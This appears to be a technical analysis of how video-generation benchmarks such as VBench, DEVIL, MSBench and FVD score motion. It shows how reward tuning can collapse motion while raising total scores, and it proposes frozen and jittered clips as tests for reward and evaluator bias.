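VBench combines seven dimensions into a quality score. The code for the public VBench leaderboard gives Dynamic Degree a weight of 0.5 and each of the other six a weight of 1. Before averaging, VBench rescales every dimension, as *Reward Forcing* (2025) sets out:

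$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{min}}{\text{max}-\text{min}}$$

Each dimension has a fixed minimum and maximum. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, lists them as 0.146 and 1 for subject consistency and 0.706 and 0.998 for motion smoothness. The total then gives the quality score four times the weight of the semantic score, which measures agreement with the prompt. Dynamic Degree therefore makes up only 6 per cent of the total.

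Freezing a clip raises its scores on four VBench dimensions other than Dynamic Degree. *VBench++* (2024), an extended version of the suite, explains that VBench includes Dynamic Degree because a completely static video can score well on the other temporal dimensions.

The table applies the official weights to the scores that Choi and colleagues report for untuned Wan2.1-1.3B without guidance. The last two columns show what would happen if every clip froze with its picture quality unchanged, assuming smoothness reaches the top of its range.

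| Dimension | Weight | Untuned score | Untuned, normalised | Frozen, normalised | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 1 | 91.78 | 90.4 | 100 | +9.6 |
| Background consistency | 1 | 95.14 | 93.4 | 100 | +6.6 |
| Temporal flickering | 1 | 98.95 | 97.2 | 100 | +2.8 |
| Motion smoothness | 1 | 98.48 | 95.6 | 100 | +4.4 |
| Aesthetic quality | 1 | 52.43 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 0 |
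| Imaging quality | 1 | 54.75 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 0 |
| Dynamic Degree | 0.5 | 54.17 | 54.2 | 0 | −27.1 |

The changes add up to −3.7, which, divided by the total weight of 6.5, lowers the quality score by 0.57 points, from 78.59 to 78.03. If the semantic score stays at 65.73, removing all movement lowers the VBench total by less than half a point, from 76.02 to 75.57. A 4-point increase in imaging quality would more than make up for this. The semantic score would probably fall somewhat, since one of its nine dimensions tests for human actions, but a single frame can often show which action is meant.

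Choi and colleagues' real runs show the same problem, with the total rising in one case of motion collapse and falling in another. Tuning on HPSv3 together with VideoReward's text and motion scores reduced Dynamic Degree from 54.17 to 5.56 but raised the total from 76.02 to 80.39. Tuning on VideoReward alone reduced Dynamic Degree to 2.78 and the total to 71.04. Adding the optical-flow reward to the first combination raised its total by 3.74 points, to 84.13. The return of motion alone contributed 4.3 points, so the other dimensions must have fallen slightly.

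An equally weighted average is more sensitive to motion. Su and colleagues average six raw scores, so Dynamic Degree has a weight of one sixth. In their slower run with a fixed target, this average fell from 81.38 to 73.42 as the clips became static.

The quality score is also a weak test of picture quality. *DisCa* (2026), a paper on faster video generation, reports that output from another acceleration method had a quality score only 6.3 per cent lower than normal output, even though it was completely blurred or had collapsed. *DisCa* therefore uses the semantic score as its main measure, although that score does not directly measure how much a clip moves.

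WorldJen's comparison of six generators suggests why VBench's total score separates generators so poorly. On most VBench dimensions, the normalised scores of the best and worst generators were less than 3 points apart. On Dynamic Degree they were 12 points apart, but that dimension gets only half weight in the total.

### One untuned generator, four starting points

The Dynamic Degree of untuned Wan2.1-1.3B ranges from 48.61 to 68.06, depending on who measured it and how.

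| Source | Dynamic Degree | Guidance scale | Sampling steps | Frames | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 48.61 | 4.5 | 50 | 81 | 300 from VidProM |
| Choi and colleagues | 54.17 | None | 16 | 53 | VBench, expanded |
| Choi and colleagues | 65.28 | 5 | 16 | 53 | VBench, expanded |
| Su and colleagues | 68.06 | 6 | 50 | 81 | VBench |

Choi and colleagues isolated only the effect of guidance, by measuring the generator with and without it under otherwise equal conditions. Guidance raised Dynamic Degree by 11 points. This figure can't serve as a general correction, because guidance lowered the Dynamic Degree of SkyReels-I2V from 64.63 to 47.97 in the same work.

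The gap between 65.28 and 68.06 is tiny by comparison. VBench measures Dynamic Degree on 72 prompts, so with one clip per prompt the two scores correspond to 47 and 49 moving clips. For scores in this range, random variation between clips can produce a standard deviation of up to 5.6 points. *SemanticDialect* (2026), a method for compressing video generators, generates three clips per prompt to make the scores more stable, which would lower that maximum to 3.2 points.

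Fu and colleagues' lower figure, 48.61, is harder to explain. Prompts from VidProM, a collection that people wrote for text-to-video systems, may ask for less action than VBench's. But one clip for each of 300 prompts cannot produce 48.61, because the nearest possible scores are 48.33 and 48.67. The figure matches 35 out of 72, so it may come from VBench's prompts. Several of the tuned generators' scores, including 14.24 and 44.41, fit neither number of clips. This uncertainty matters for the claim that GraftOOD restored motion almost to its original level, but it hardly affects the finding of motion collapse, since a different set of prompts is unlikely to account for a fall to 4.86.

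The choice of baseline can change the apparent size of a remedy's effect. RVM's result of 75.00 is 26 points above Fu and colleagues' baseline but only 7 above Su and colleagues'. VBench totals are also hard to compare because papers do not always combine the same dimensions. *Prospective Forcing* (2026), which concerns long videos, leaves colour out of the semantic score because none of its 200 prompts tests it. Omitting flicker from its separate score for long videos raises Dynamic Degree's share of the quality score from 7.7 to 9.1 per cent.

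### DEVIL and quality at equal movement

Quality scores also need to account for how much a clip moves. *Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2024) introduced DEVIL, a protocol that plots background consistency, smoothness and naturalness against the amount of movement in each clip. Li and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that clips with little movement receive inflated quality scores.

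A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Generator A makes 90 still clips with a consistency of 0.99 and 10 moving clips with a consistency of 0.80. Generator B makes 50 still clips, also at 0.99, and 50 moving clips at 0.85. B matches A on still clips and beats it on moving ones, yet A has the higher average, 0.97 against 0.92, because it makes more still clips. Comparing the generators at each level of movement removes A's advantage.

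DEVIL also takes the prompt into account. *Dynamic-I2V* (2025), which adapts the protocol to generators that animate an image, describes how GPT-4o first rates the movement each prompt calls for from 1 to 5. The protocol then gives three results:

- Dynamics range measures whether the generator can make both calm and lively clips.
- Dynamics controllability measures whether calm prompts lead to calm clips and lively prompts to lively ones.
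- Dynamics-based quality measures smoothness, consistency and naturalness in relation to the amount of movement.

A generator that shakes every picture might score well on Dynamic Degree, but it should score badly on controllability, because prompts for calm scenes would also produce moving clips. A generator that freezes everything should also score badly on controllability.

DEVIL's own measure of movement combines seven components, including optical flow and changes in image features, but it is not a settled standard. *MSBench* (2026), a benchmark for videos with several shots, found that the official combination agreed only moderately with its annotators. It kept the components but chose new weights to fit human ratings of 218 videos. It also measures each shot separately so that a cut does not count as movement.

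### Separate scores for amount and plausibility

MSBench scores the plausibility of motion separately from its amount. For plausibility, the vision-language model Qwen3.8 checks each video at 10 frames per second against a list of failures that includes deformed bodies, objects that appear or vanish, faulty motion, and violations of common sense or gravity. A checklist was necessary because free-form ratings quickly reached the top of the scale. The list counts a subject that should move but stays frozen as a failure, which closes the loophole in VideoReward's motion-quality score. But the model does not receive the script, so it could detect a runner frozen in mid-stride but not a woman who stands still when the script calls for her to walk away.

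*VMBench* (2025), a motion benchmark, includes a learned score called CAS. A video network estimates the probability that a clip belongs to each of several quality classes, and the score is the average of the class values weighted by those probabilities. A clip with equal chances of being "poor" (0.25) and "fair" (0.5) would score 0.375. The network takes 16 frames "sampled at a rate of 4". If this means every fourth frame, the network would receive pictures with the same spacing from a hold-4 clip as from the original, so the score could not reflect the stutter.

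WorldJen also has a separate score for the amount of motion. This score varied by 11.5 points across its six generators, about as much as Dynamic Degree did. None of these benchmarks has yet been the main test of a remedy for motion collapse, so how the tuned generators would score on them is unknown.

### Fréchet video distance

To calculate the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), a video-recognition network turns every clip into a list of features. The measure then compares their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ in the real set $r$ and the generated set $g$:

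$$\mathrm{FVD} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The result depends on what the features describe. Suppose one feature reflects appearance and another movement, and only their means differ between the two sets. If tuning reduces the gap in appearance from 4 to 2 but widens the gap in movement from 1 to 2, the distance falls from 17 to 8, which counts as an improvement even though the movement has become less realistic.

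In Ye and colleagues' supervised run on SVD, FVD improved while Dynamic Degree halved, which fits this pattern. The survey *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025) lists FVD among the measures that cannot quantify how fluid or stable motion is. The SVD result is only indirect evidence that FVD is biased towards frame quality, because tuning changed both appearance and movement. Computing FVD for frozen copies of the same clips would separate their effects.

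### Checks for a tuned generator

Developers should report motion beside the reward throughout training, because motion can fall sharply between two checkpoints. When Su and colleagues resumed their slower run on pairs chosen for motion, Dynamic Degree was 75.0 at step 325, 69.4 at step 350 and 66.7 at step 375. That was still close to the untuned generator's 68.06, but 25 updates later the score was 47.2. Developers should also report average displacement and measure the untuned generator again under the same settings, with guidance both on and off if the tuned version runs without it.

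Comparing ordinary clips with frozen and jittered copies can expose a bad reward before tuning starts. The frozen copies test whether the reward favours stillness, and the jittered ones, like Li and colleagues' fabricated-motion pairs, test whether it scores shaking as movement. More than one kind of alteration is needed because a reward can pass with one and fail with another. In Li and colleagues' tests, VideoScore ranked the original above a smoothly slowed clip 74 per cent of the time, but above a clip with a frozen middle section only 40 per cent of the time. The composite reward failed both comparisons, ranking the original first in 34 per cent of those with the slowed clip and 11 per cent of those with the partly frozen one. The same copies can also test evaluation measures such as Dynamic Degree, which would pass with frozen clips and fail with jittered ones.

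Developers need an evaluator that was not used in training, but it may still share the reward's bias. VisionReward's score, for example, rose as motion collapsed. Developers should therefore choose an evaluator that has passed the frozen and jittered tests. If the generator was trained on an optical-flow reward, Dynamic Degree is no longer an independent measure because it also uses optical flow. A test based on tracked points or a plausibility checklist would be more informative.

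Finally, people should compare clips that differ only in motion. Li and colleagues' study of clips with repeated frames shows that raters notice such differences easily. To apply this method to a tuned generator, developers could slow or freeze its clips and ask raters whether they prefer the original or altered versions. If raters prefer the originals, the restored motion is probably worth having, but if they often prefer the altered versions, much of the gain in Dynamic Degree may be shaking or deformation.
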